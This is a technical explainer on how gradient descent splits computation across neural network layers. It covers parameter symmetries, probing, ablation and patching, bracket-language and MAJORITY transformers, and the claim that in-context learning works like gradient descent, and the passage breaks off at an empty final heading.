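# Unexpected solutions found by gradient descent, and what they show about the function of neural network layers

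## What it means to say that a layer has a function

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its input, which might be a photograph, a sentence or a pair of integers, is represented as a list of numbers and passes through a series of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers and produces a new one. Training sets the adjustable numbers, called weights, which then stay fixed while the lists passed between layers, called activations, change with each input. In the simplest kind of layer, each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, so the layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, called a matrix. Most networks put a nonlinear step between these layers, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step, a stack of these layers could compute only what a single matrix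 can.

Training sets the weights by reducing a loss, a number that usually measures how wrong the final output is, averaged over a collection of examples. Gradient descent calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Every layer changes, but the loss is calculated directly only from the final output, not from the lists in between. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

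Researchers often assign functions to layers. They usually say that the early layers of an image network detect edges, and that the feed-forward layers of a language model look up facts. These claims are about how a network computes its output, and two networks with identical outputs could compute them differently.

### The parts of a transformer

Much of the research on this subject concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding table gives each token a starting list of numbers. From there on, the network keeps one list for every position in the text, and its layers modify those lists. A standard transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with h for the activations that enter the layer:

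h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

The plus signs are the residual connections. Each part computes a correction and adds it to what was already there, so the activations at any depth equal the embedding plus everything earlier parts have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the activations by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are short lists of numbers. It then computes a score by taking the dot product of one position's query with another position's key and dividing by the square root of the lists' length. A function called softmax turns each query's scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The resulting table, called the attention pattern, shows how much each position draws on each other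 position. The head averages the values according to that table, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ usually makes the list h much longer, σ is the nonlinear step, W₂ returns the list to its original length, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants. Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which bring the activations to a standard scale. For a fixed input, such a step is close to multiplying by a single number and applying a linear map that the neighbouring matrices can absorb, so analysts often leave it out of their formulas.

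According to Barez and colleagues, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward parts often transform features and retrieve facts. Attention is the only part of the architecture that can carry information from one position to another, so any trained transformer that needs to do this must use it. The architecture does not similarly guarantee that feed-forward parts hold facts. If they do, that is a result of training, and it can only be discovered by examining trained models.

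### Three grounds for a claim

A claim about what a layer does can rest on the designer's intention. An engineer adds a module to a network, calls it a memory or a planner, and connects it to suit that purpose. The engineer chooses the name before training, so unless the wiring rules out every other use, the name is a prediction about what the module will learn to do.

Another ground for saying that a layer has a function is a construction, a set of weights that a theorist writes by hand to prove that an architecture can solve a task. Work of this kind goes back at least to Minsky and Papert, who in 1969 studied which functions certain kinds of network can and cannot represent. Each layer in a construction has a known job because the theorist gave it one. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

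The remaining ground for saying that a layer has a function is observation of the trained network. In a well-known case, researchers studied how a small transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward parts continues sequences with a repetition, such as A B C A B, where the sensible next token is C. They found that a head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the first B. A head in the later layer, known as an induction head, matches the current B against that information, attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. As evidence for this account, Barez and colleagues note that removing the induction heads damages the model's ability to use its context, and that the heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as that ability improves sharply. They add that the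 mechanism is more complex in larger models.

A claim about function can mean much less when it rests only on observation. A researcher may see that an attention head attends to the previous token and name the head accordingly. The survey cites findings that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, so the pattern may have little to do with the output, and researchers need experiments to find out whether it does.

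### Probes, ablation and patching

A probe tests whether a property of the input can be predicted from a layer's activations. The researcher records the activations h for many inputs whose property is known, such as whether a word is a noun, and trains a small classifier to predict that property from h. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. High accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the layer, but not that any later layer uses it, since it may be left over from earlier processing. A powerful probe may also compute the property itself when the layer has not already done so. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels.

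Ablation means removing a component and measuring how the network's performance changes. The next layer still needs an input, so researchers replace the component's activation with a substitute. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists the usual ones: zeros, the component's average activation, random values, or its activation on some other input. A sharp drop in performance suggests that the behaviour depends on the component, although an unnatural substitute can also disrupt later layers. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the component has no role, since another part of the network may supply the same information. A variant called amnesic probing deletes only the information a probe found. If w is the direction in which a linear probe reads the property, the researcher replaces h by h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w, and checks whether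 the behaviour gets worse.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations during one run with activations stored from its run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activations at one layer and one position with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the inserted activations were sufficient, in that context, to carry the difference between the two prompts.

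This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it depends on how researchers corrupt the prompt and which metric they use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different choices could lead to different interpretations, and gave tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range of behaviour. Researchers use these methods to find circuits, subsets of components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

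### Two multiplications that make six

A network with two weights is enough to show why the loss leaves the layers' jobs open. Its first layer multiplies the input x by w₁, its second layer multiplies the result by w₂, and there is no nonlinear step. The task is to output 6x. For inputs whose average square is one, the squared-error loss, with the customary factor of one half, is

L = (w₁w₂ − 6)²/2

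The loss is zero whenever the two weights multiply to six, so the pairs 2 and 3, 1 and 6, 60 and 0.1, and −2 and −3 all do equally well.

Which point does training find? The loss changes with w₁ at the rate (w₁w₂ − 6)w₂, and with w₂ at the rate (w₁w₂ − 6)w₁. Suppose training starts at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0. The output is zero and the loss is 18. The rate for w₁ is 0 and the rate for w₂ is −18, so a step of size 0.01 leaves w₁ at 3, raises w₂ to 0.18 and brings the loss down to about 14.9. With very small steps the path becomes a smooth curve, the gradient flow, along which

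dw₁/dt = (6 − w₁w₂)w₂ and dw₂/dt = (6 − w₁w₂)w₁

If we multiply the left-hand equation by 2w₁ and the right-hand one by 2w₂, the left-hand sides become the rates at which w₁² and w₂² change, and both right-hand sides become 2(6 − w₁w₂)w₁w₂. The squares therefore change at the same rate, so w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value throughout training.

That settles the end point. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve the general case for positive weights. If c is the starting value of w₁² − w₂² and α is the target, here 6, then

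w₁ = √((c + √(c² + 4α²))/2) and w₂ = α/w₁

Gradient descent starting at (0.1, 0.1) has c = 0 and ends with both weights near √6, about 2.45. Starting at (3, 0) gives c = 9. The inner root is then √225 = 15, so w₁ ends at √12, about 3.46, and w₂ at about 1.73. Both networks multiply every input by six, including inputs outside the training examples, but they divide the multiplication differently between their layers.

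All three grounds for a claim apply to this toy network. A theorist who wants to prove that two multiplications can produce 6x will probably choose w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. The proof is correct, but these weights give w₁² − w₂² = −5, so gradient flow reaches them only from starts that satisfy the same equation, and a random start almost never does. A designer who labelled the layers "doubler" and "tripler" would be wrong about nearly every trained copy. An observer who measures a weight of 2.45 in one trained copy describes that copy correctly, but the description won't fit a copy trained from a different random start.

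Of the experimental methods, only patching an activation from one network into the other reveals the difference between them. A linear probe on the first layer reads the final answer, 6x, with perfect accuracy in both networks, because w₁x differs from 6x only by a constant factor, which the probe can learn. This does not show that the first layer has already multiplied by six. Ablating the layer with zeros raises the loss from 0 to 18 in both networks, which shows that the layer is necessary but not which multiplication it performs. Patching between two runs of the same network works perfectly in both. Inserting the middle activation for x = 1 into a run on x = 2 lowers the output from 12 to 6. But when the balanced network's middle activation for x = 1, which is 2.45, is inserted into the other network, the second layer turns it into about 4.24 instead of 6.

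*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proved that a similar conservation law holds in much larger networks. At every neuron of a fully connected network, gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared size of the incoming weights and that of the outgoing weights. Real training takes finite steps, so it preserves this difference only approximately. In the toy model, one step of size s multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − s²(w₁w₂ − 6)², so the difference shrinks a little each time. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, bound the corresponding drift for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the loss from small batches of examples. If the gradients stay bounded, the drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the step size. Nguyen and Montúfar checked the attention weights of a small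 six-layer language model over 20,000 updates. Many of the quantities that should stay constant in theory drifted less than comparison quantities that need not, though in parts of two layers this held only for the first 5,000 updates.

Common additions to gradient descent change the end point again. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Marcotte and colleagues show that this shrinks the difference w₁² − w₂² towards zero, so the two weights finish equal in size wherever they began. They also analyse a simplified form of Adam, a widely used training procedure, that follows only the sign of each gradient. For two single weights, it conserves |w₁| − |w₂| instead, so training from (3, 0) leads to about (4.37, 1.37), a third way of splitting the same task between the weights. The starting values and the update rule determine which split results, and neither contains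 any information about multiplying by six.

### A matrix between two layers

Layers of ordinary width have far more room for this. Let the first layer multiply by a matrix W₁ and the second by W₂, again with nothing nonlinear between them. Take any invertible matrix Q, that is, any matrix whose effect another matrix Q⁻¹ can undo. Replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹. Then

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

and the output stays the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) uses this as an opening example of how one function can belong to many settings of the weights. A small case makes the consequence for claims about layers easier to see. Suppose the first layer passes on two numbers, a and b, and Q turns them into a + b and b. An observer could now truthfully report that the first layer adds. The second layer subtracts b again before doing anything else, and the addition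 has no bearing on what the network computes.

Nguyen and Montúfar study two layers of 2×2 matrices trained to scale their input. They count four independent ways to change the weights without changing the output, but only three independent quantities that training conserves. These quantities determine how strongly each layer stretches its input but leave a rotation undetermined, so the final weights depend on more than the starting balance between the layers.

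The same trick works inside attention. If we multiply a head's queries by an invertible matrix and its keys by the matching inverse, every score stays the same, because the scores depend only on the products of queries and keys. This change invalidates a description of what an individual entry of the query means, but not a description of the attention pattern. Fewer such changes are possible when there is a nonlinear step between layers. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that in a ReLU network we can still reorder the neurons of a layer, or scale up a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and scale down its outgoing weights to match. A general rotation applied before the ReLU could not be undone after it.

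None of this changes the network's output. An invertible matrix is a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation, possibly with a mirror reflection, and the next layer reverses it all, so the two layers together still multiply by W₂W₁. A single layer may still be hard to interpret. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every perfect solution for two-layer linear networks and found that the activations in the middle can take almost any arrangement. In one demonstration, the points representing a set of items formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still solved its task. A linear decoder trained on one solution quickly lost accuracy as they moved the weights through equivalent solutions. They also produced the elephant in a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits, without changing any of its answers on the training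 set.

Those elephants appeared in the digit network only after a deliberate second optimisation. Ordinary training from small starting weights had given the network activations that reflected the digit classes. Braun and colleagues also prove that the perfect solutions of a linear network that best tolerate random changes to the weights all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which is determined by the training data. If training favours robust or small weights, it can therefore rule out many of the solutions that the loss allows.

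Two layers that differ by an inserted matrix carry out the same steps in different coordinates, and anyone who knows the matrix can translate one into the other. This doesn't work for two different algorithms, even if they give the same results. For example, a program can sort a list by swapping neighbours until none are out of order, or by splitting the list, sorting the halves and merging them. Both methods return the same list, but no rescaling or rotation of the intermediate results turns one into the other. If gradient descent reaches solutions that differ in this way, a claim about what a layer does can be wrong about the algorithm, not just the coordinates, even when the network answers every question correctly. It then matters whether the available evidence fits only one explanation.

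## Solutions built by hand and solutions found by training

An architecture can express an algorithm if at least one setting of its weights makes the network carry it out. Training learns the algorithm if gradient descent, starting from random weights, arrives at such a setting. A construction proves that an algorithm is expressible. Whether training learns it depends on how often that algorithm emerges across many runs that differ only in their seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. The two-weight network above can express "double, then triple", but almost no run would reach it.

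Theorists also pick conditions that make a proof easy. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes a hand-built transformer that recognises strings of round brackets nested at most two deep. It first marks each opening bracket that is directly followed by a closing one, along with that closing bracket. In (())(()()), this marks the three inner pairs. It then skips the marked brackets and repeats the search, which finds the two outer pairs. The construction needs hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and it has no normalisation steps. Most trained transformers use softmax attention and normalisation, so even a correct proof of this kind is weak evidence of what they learn. Constructions still serve as hypotheses about trained networks, and the claim that each transformer layer performs a step of gradient descent came from one.

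### Brackets and stacks

A Dyck language is the set of correctly nested strings made from one or more types of bracket. With round and curly brackets, {()} belongs to the language but ({)} does not. A bounded Dyck language also limits how deep the nesting can go. A network trained on such a language reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. Any opening bracket can come next unless the nesting has reached the maximum depth, but the only closing bracket that can come next is the partner of the last unclosed opening bracket.

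The textbook way to find that partner is to use a stack. A program puts each opening bracket on top of a pile and removes the top one whenever a closing bracket arrives, so the top of the pile determines which closing bracket may come next. In 2020, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang reported attention heads that seemed to do something similar, because they put most of their weight on the last unclosed bracket. In 2021, Yao and colleagues published a mathematical construction with two layers. The observed heads and the construction both supported the view that the second attention layer points to the top of the stack.

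Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* whether trained networks usually work this way. They call a method myopic if it examines one component at a time, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix. They used theory to describe all the attention patterns that can solve the task, and experiments to examine the patterns that training produces.

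### One string, two attention patterns

A short example shows how a network can work without the pointer. In the prefix { ( { }, preceded by a start token, the first { and the ( are still open, so the only legal closing bracket is a round one. The table lists each bracket's depth after the network has read it, which is the convention Wen and colleagues use.

| Token | Depth | Stack-like weight | Uniform weight | Value |
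|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 1/7 | none |
| { | 1 | 0 | 1/7 | +1 in slot "curly, level 1" |
| ( | 2 | 1 | 1/7 | +1 in slot "round, level 2" |
| ( | 3 | 0 | 1/7 | +1 in slot "round, level 3" |
| ) | 2 | 0 | 1/7 | −1 in slot "round, level 3" |
| { | 3 | 0 | 1/7 | +1 in slot "curly, level 3" |
| } | 2 | 0 | 1/7 | −1 in slot "curly, level 3" |

Both versions need the depth at each position, which the first layer can compute using uniform attention, where every position gets the same weight. Let opening brackets have the value +1 and closing brackets −1. At the last position, the average over the seven tokens is (4 − 2)/7 = 2/7. A separate number is the share of start tokens, 1/7. Dividing the average by this share gives 2, the correct depth. The start token is essential because without it the prefixes ( and (( would both average to +1.

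In the stack-like pattern, the second layer puts all its attention weight on the first round bracket. It retrieves +1 in the slot "round, level 2", and the feed-forward part only has to allow a round closing bracket when the retrieved type is "round".

Under uniform attention, the second layer averages all the values. The two matched pairs cancel, since each closing bracket subtracts what its partner added. This leaves 1/7 in "curly, level 1" and 1/7 in "round, level 2", and a normalisation step scales both up to about 0.71 however long the string is. The feed-forward part also receives the current depth, 2, through the residual connection. It reads the slot at level 2, which contains "round", and permits the same bracket as before.

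The second version still contains the stack. Attention puts its full contents in one list, and the feed-forward part picks out the top. The attention pattern alone would show equal weights everywhere and no trace of brackets, although the network answers correctly.

### The balance condition

Cancellation is the general principle, and Wen and colleagues prove how far it reaches. They assume a minimal first layer, meaning one whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. Write e_open for that output at some opening bracket, e_close for the output at its partner, and e_q and e_q′ for the outputs at any two closing brackets that leave something still open. W_Q and W_K are the second layer's query and key matrices. The balance condition is

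(e_open − e_close)ᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q (e_q − e_q′) = 0

The expression e_openᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q e_q is the score between the closing bracket at the current position and an earlier opening bracket. The condition therefore requires the scores of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket to differ by the same amount at every closing bracket from which the network attends. The value vectors can then offset this difference so that the two brackets' contributions cancel.

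The proof that a perfect network must satisfy this resembles the pumping lemma, a classic result about simple formal languages which says that long strings contain a piece that can repeat any number of times. Start with a prefix that ends in a closing bracket, and insert β copies of a matched pair such as. These copies change nothing about which bracket may come next. Call the second layer's attention output without them v, and let p be what one pair adds to it. After normalisation, the output is

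(v + βp)/‖v + βp‖

If p is not zero, this approaches p/‖p‖ as β grows and the information about the unclosed brackets fades, so a network that is correct at every length needs p = 0. In the example above, if each closing bracket subtracted 0.9 instead of 1, a hundred extra pairs would leave a residue of 10, making the stack entries of size 1 hard to detect.

The formula follows from there. Each bracket contributes its value vector multiplied by the exponential of its score. Two such contributions can add up to zero only if the vectors point in opposite directions and their lengths agree, which gives

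exp(score of open − score of close) = ‖W_V e_close‖/‖W_V e_open‖

where W_V is the value matrix (after a step that removes the mean). The right-hand side doesn't involve the current position at all, so the gap between the scores can't depend on it either.

Uniform attention passes trivially, because setting W_Q and W_K to zero makes every score zero, whatever the embeddings are. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers, a start token and no information about positions can generate a Dyck language at any length. They also trained a real network with its attention fixed to be uniform, and it reached more than 99 per cent accuracy.

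A weaker version holds for networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N. The leftover from a matched pair, relative to the contribution of a short reference prefix, is at most a constant divided by N.

The converse result, that balance is enough for a perfect solution, depends on assumptions about the architecture. The proof uses a strong feed-forward part, a six-layer network whose width grows with the square of both the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. This network in effect does the stack lookup. The proof also places the normalisation step right after attention, before the residual connection adds the layer's input. Wen and colleagues note that in the standard GPT arrangement, where normalisation comes after that addition, similar balance conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient for strings of unlimited length, because the useful part of the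 average shrinks towards zero as the string grows.

The minimal first layer also makes it impossible for the attention layer above it to point exactly to the last unclosed bracket. That bracket is curly in `( ) { [ ]` and round in `{ } ( [ ]`. Both strings end in the same token at the same depth, so the attention scores for a curly and a round opening bracket at depth 1 are the same in both. An exact pointer would need to give the curly bracket the higher score in the first string and the round bracket the higher score in the second. The theorem therefore covers only networks that can't point exactly, and the experiments with an ordinary first layer are needed to test whether training favors the pointer when it is available.

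### What training produced

The main experiments used two bracket types, a maximum depth of four and training strings shorter than 28 brackets. Wen and colleagues used Adam to train transformers with two layers, one head per layer and activations 50 numbers wide. They measured accuracy only on closing brackets, where there is a single right answer. All models reached at least 97 per cent on strings like those in training. Most of the second-layer attention patterns didn't look like a stack. They changed with the seed and the learning rate, and when the researchers added information about positions or altered the first layer's embeddings.

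Wen and colleagues measured the disagreement between runs by subtracting one run's attention pattern from another's and summing the squared differences. They compared 40 random starts on one string, four nested pairs of one type followed by four of the other. The average was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without, compared with 2.85 for pairs of randomly generated patterns. With a minimal first layer, the average fell to 0.24, so limiting what the first layer could do also made the second layer much more consistent.

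Runs can differ by much more than the random baseline, because the random patterns spread their weight over many positions and so are never very far apart. If two runs each focused sharply on a different position in every row, they would differ by 2 per row, or about 30 on this string. Some of the other experiments exceeded the baseline. In three-layer networks the third layer's variation was between 23 and 26, against a baseline of 3.33, while the first layer's was at most 0.23 because its attention was close to uniform in every run. On incomplete strings, two-layer networks without position information reached 14.51, since some runs attended mostly to the current position and others to the start of the string. The measure establishes that runs disagree, but Wen and colleagues rely on example heat maps for the claim that few of the patterns resemble a stack.

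They also found patterns that looked meaningful but had little to do with the task. One single-layer network learned to copy bracket strings with over 90 per cent accuracy, and its attention seemed to pick out closing brackets. Picking them out doesn't help with copying, which doesn't require attention because the residual connection already carries each token to its own position.

Inspecting weight matrices one at a time is no more reliable than inspecting attention patterns that way. Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large transformer with random weights can almost certainly be pruned, by setting some weights to zero, to closely approximate either of any two given smaller transformers. The two pruned versions can be chosen so that any one matrix, picked in advance, is identical in both, so an observer can't tell from that matrix which of two different functions the network computes.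 Like the constructions earlier in this section, this result shows that such pairs exist but doesn't show that training produces them.

Wen and colleagues tested their networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, where accuracy was far from perfect. Networks with a larger balance violation tended to do worse. If imbalance worsens predictions on long strings, reducing it should help, so the researchers added a penalty to the loss. The network processed a string twice, once alone and once after some balanced brackets, and the penalty increased with the difference between its two sets of predictions. The penalty reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on the long strings. On incomplete strings, the violation no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still improved it. Because the penalty directly trains the network to make the same predictions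 with or without the preceding balanced brackets, the improvement doesn't isolate the role of attention.

These results undermine the inference that if a stack pattern solves the task, the second layer of a trained network is a stack. A particular network with a stack-like pattern may still depend on it, but testing that would take ablation or patching. Wen and colleagues say their findings don't contradict circuit-level studies of a specific model. One such study, *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), reported a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, but didn't establish whether it matches any known hand-written algorithm.

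### Reading programs out of trained networks

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough later test. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues translate a trained network into an equivalent RASP program, then delete every line they can without changing the answers much. They accept the result if the program and the network agree at every position on at least 90 per cent of inputs. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines to three.

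Their tasks include bounded Dyck languages with one bracket type. At depth four, the program begins with uniform attention, which gives the proportions of start tokens, opening brackets and closing brackets. A feed-forward step then applies thresholds so that another bracket may open if fewer than four are unclosed, one may close if any is open, and the string may end if the counts are equal. At depths two and twelve, attention gives opening and closing brackets different weights, and the later steps are more complicated versions of the same algorithm. The method did not work on the network for depth three.

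So gradient descent does find solutions with uniform attention when nobody imposes them. But the task is easier than the one Wen and colleagues studied, because with a single bracket type the model only has to track how many brackets are open and doesn't need a stack.

Huang and colleagues also found that they could extract short programs more often from networks that handled inputs longer than those seen in training, which may explain part of the earlier disorder. They trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on lengths up to 150. They could extract short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks, and nine of the fourteen formal languages, where some network handled the longer inputs. The method almost always failed on networks that could not handle them. For three of six such networks, it failed even when it only had to match their behaviour at the training lengths, where they were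 nearly perfect.

Most of the bracket networks of 2023 did well in training but worse on long strings. Perhaps their attention varied so much because they had never learned a method that works at every length. Nobody has shown that this is the reason for two bracket types, and even successful networks don't all use the same method. Training a network with ten different seeds to reverse a string of distinct characters gave nine usable programs, of which four were different.

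### Deciding which bit is more common

An even smaller example, MAJORITY, can be examined completely. The task is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. In 2022, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith proved that a one-layer transformer can solve it. Their construction sets all query and key weights to zero, so attention is uniform and computes the average of the bits. A classifier then checks whether the average exceeds one half.

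Elimadi (2026) trained a minimal network on the task to see whether it would do the same, and described the work in an informal blog post, *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY*. Each token's embedding is a single number. The network has one attention head, followed by an average over all positions and then a linear classifier. It has no feed-forward part, residual connections, normalisation or position information.

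All ten runs with softmax attention, trained on strings of length 11, found similar solutions, and none found the hand-built construction. The score was about +0.55 between equal tokens and about −0.55 between unequal ones. Uniform attention would make the two scores the same. In this model a score is the product of two embeddings and two weights, so opposite scores mean that training gave 0 and 1 opposite embeddings. The scores differ by about 1.10, and e^1.10 is about 3, so every token attends about three times as strongly to each equal token as to each unequal one.

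This still counts correctly for an input of six ones and five zeros, with the values +1 and −1. A position that holds a one computes (6×3 − 5)/(6×3 + 5), about 0.57, and a position that holds a zero computes (6 − 5×3)/(6 + 5×3), about −0.43. The average over all eleven positions is 0.113, while uniform attention gives 1/11, or 0.091. Both are positive, so both networks output "more ones", the trained one by a wider margin.

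Elimadi has no formal account of why the runs settle where they do, but the margin suggests one. Let the scores be c and −c, and let m be the true average of a nearly tied string. The network's output is then approximately

m(1 + t − t²), where t = tanh c

The factor in brackets is 1 for uniform attention and reaches its maximum of 1.25 at t = ½, or c ≈ 0.549, which agrees with the scores in the post. The classifier is closest to a mistake on near-ties, so a loss that rewards confident answers would push the scores towards this value. If this explanation is right, training would move away from uniform attention even though uniform attention is a correct solution.

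Adam solved the task in this one-number model, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent did no better than chance. Elimadi also trained with saturated attention, which the proof uses and which divides the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score. Only five of ten runs on odd-length strings succeeded. One of these came close to the construction, with a gap of 0.09 between the two scores, an exception to the post's claim that gradient descent never finds it. Training became reliable with 10,000 to 30,000 training strings instead of 1,000, and again led to clustering.

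The accuracy figures are less consistent than the scores. Elimadi reports 100 per cent at length 301 after training at length 11, but a later comparison in the same post gives an average of 95.5 per cent at length 100 for random odd-length training.

Huang and colleagues trained a different small transformer on the same task and found a solution much closer to the textbook one. All ten of their seeds yielded the same program, equivalent to the one for finding the most frequent character. Attention collects the proportions of the tokens, and the larger proportion determines the answer. The architectures probably account for the difference. Elimadi's model averages over all positions after the attention layer, so attention doesn't have to do the counting. If every token attended only to its own kind, each position would return its own value and the averaging step would count the bits by itself.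 Huang and colleagues read the answer at a separator token after the string, which gets information about the bits only through attention, so the architecture as well as the ten runs supports the claim that attention does the counting in their network.

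## Does each transformer layer perform one step of gradient descent?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained network to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A language model given "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →" will usually continue with "maison". Its weights don't change while it processes the prompt, so any learning of this kind has to happen in the activations.

In 2022 and 2023, several groups proposed that transformers learn from examples in the prompt by running gradient descent on them, with each attention layer carrying out one step. This gradient descent would adjust a much smaller model that exists only in the activations, and it would start afresh with every prompt. It would be separate from training, which changes the transformer's own weights over thousands of updates and ends before anyone uses the network. Below, "training" means only the process that sets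 the transformer's weights, and an "inner step" is a step of gradient descent inside the activations.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the hypothesis its best-known form and a construction to go with it. Akyürek and colleagues published another construction at about the same time, but theirs needs a chain of layers for a single step.

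### An inner step made of attention

The task is linear regression. A prompt contains N examples, each with a list of numbers x_i and a label y_i = w·x_i, where the hidden weights w are the same for every example. The prompt ends with a query, an x without a label, and the network has to predict the label. Every prompt has different hidden weights, so the network can't memorise them.

An ordinary program could start from the guess w = 0 and lower the squared error (1/2N) Σ (w·x_i − y_i)² by gradient descent. One step with learning rate η changes w by

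Δw = (η/N) Σ (y_i − w·x_i) x_i

The construction never stores w. After the step, the error on example i is (w + Δw)·x_i − y_i. The old w would make exactly the same error if the label were y_i − Δw·x_i, so the network can leave w alone and subtract Δw·x_i from each label instead. Starting from w = 0, the amount to subtract from label j is

Δw·x_j = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i·x_j)

This is a sum over the examples, weighted by the dot product of two inputs, and attention can compute such sums. Suppose each token contains both an x and its y. The query and key matrices select the x part, the value matrix selects the y part and reverses its sign, and the output matrix multiplies by η/N. The residual connection then adds the result to the token, which changes y_j to y_j − Δw·x_j. The query token's y part starts at zero and ends at −Δw·x, so reversing its sign gives the prediction.

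The construction needs linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

Suppose there are two examples and the hidden rule adds the two numbers in x, so w = (1, 1). Let η/N be 0.2. The correct answer to the query is 2.

| Token | x | Label slot at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Example 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
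| Query | (1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1.32 |

One step of ordinary gradient descent gives Δw = 0.2 × [2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)] = (0.8, 0.2), so the prediction for the query is 1. In the attention layer, the query's scores with the two examples are 2 and 1, and the examples' values are −2 and −1. The weighted sum is −5. Multiplying it by 0.2 gives −1, and reversing the sign gives 1, the same prediction. The layer also reduces the examples' labels to 0.4 and 0.8 by subtracting the predictions of w = (0.8, 0.2). A second layer with the same weights uses these remainders to raise the query's prediction to 1.32, just as a second step of gradient descent would.

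### What trained networks did

To test whether training reaches this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, drawing new tasks for every update. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose single gradient descent step used the learning rate that worked best. On 10,000 new prompts, the two layers had practically the same loss and applied almost identical linear rules to the query.

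Two different algorithms could still agree on outputs, so the researchers also compared the weights. Only certain products of the matrices affect the output, and one product can be scaled up if another is scaled down to compensate, as with the two multiplications in the toy network. After the researchers corrected for this, the trained weights visibly resembled the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that performed equally well. The trained and constructed layers also got worse together on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers scaled each update to three quarters of its size and applied the trained layer 50 times in a row, the loss followed that of 50 steps of gradient descent.

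Here, unlike in the bracket networks, training found the solution that a construction had predicted, but one layer of linear attention can implement few alternatives. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best weights for such a layer carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient. The result of training also depends on the data. When von Oswald and colleagues reused a fixed set of only 128 tasks, the trained layer did not align with gradient descent, but with a few thousand tasks it aligned almost perfectly.

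Small changes to the set-up break the rule of one step per layer. Language models don't receive a question and its answer in a single token, so the researchers also put each x and y in separate tokens and trained a two-layer network. It matched one inner step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before its loss dropped, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the first layer copies each x and its y into one token and the second layer takes the step.

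A single attention head with softmax could not match one step of gradient descent, and two heads came closer but still did not match it. The second head helps because e^a is roughly 1 + a for a small attention score a, so it can subtract the unwanted 1. The trained weights showed this cancellation. Adding layer normalisation also made the match worse, so the clearest evidence comes from models without softmax or layer normalisation, which are the least like the transformers in use.

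### Correcting for curvature

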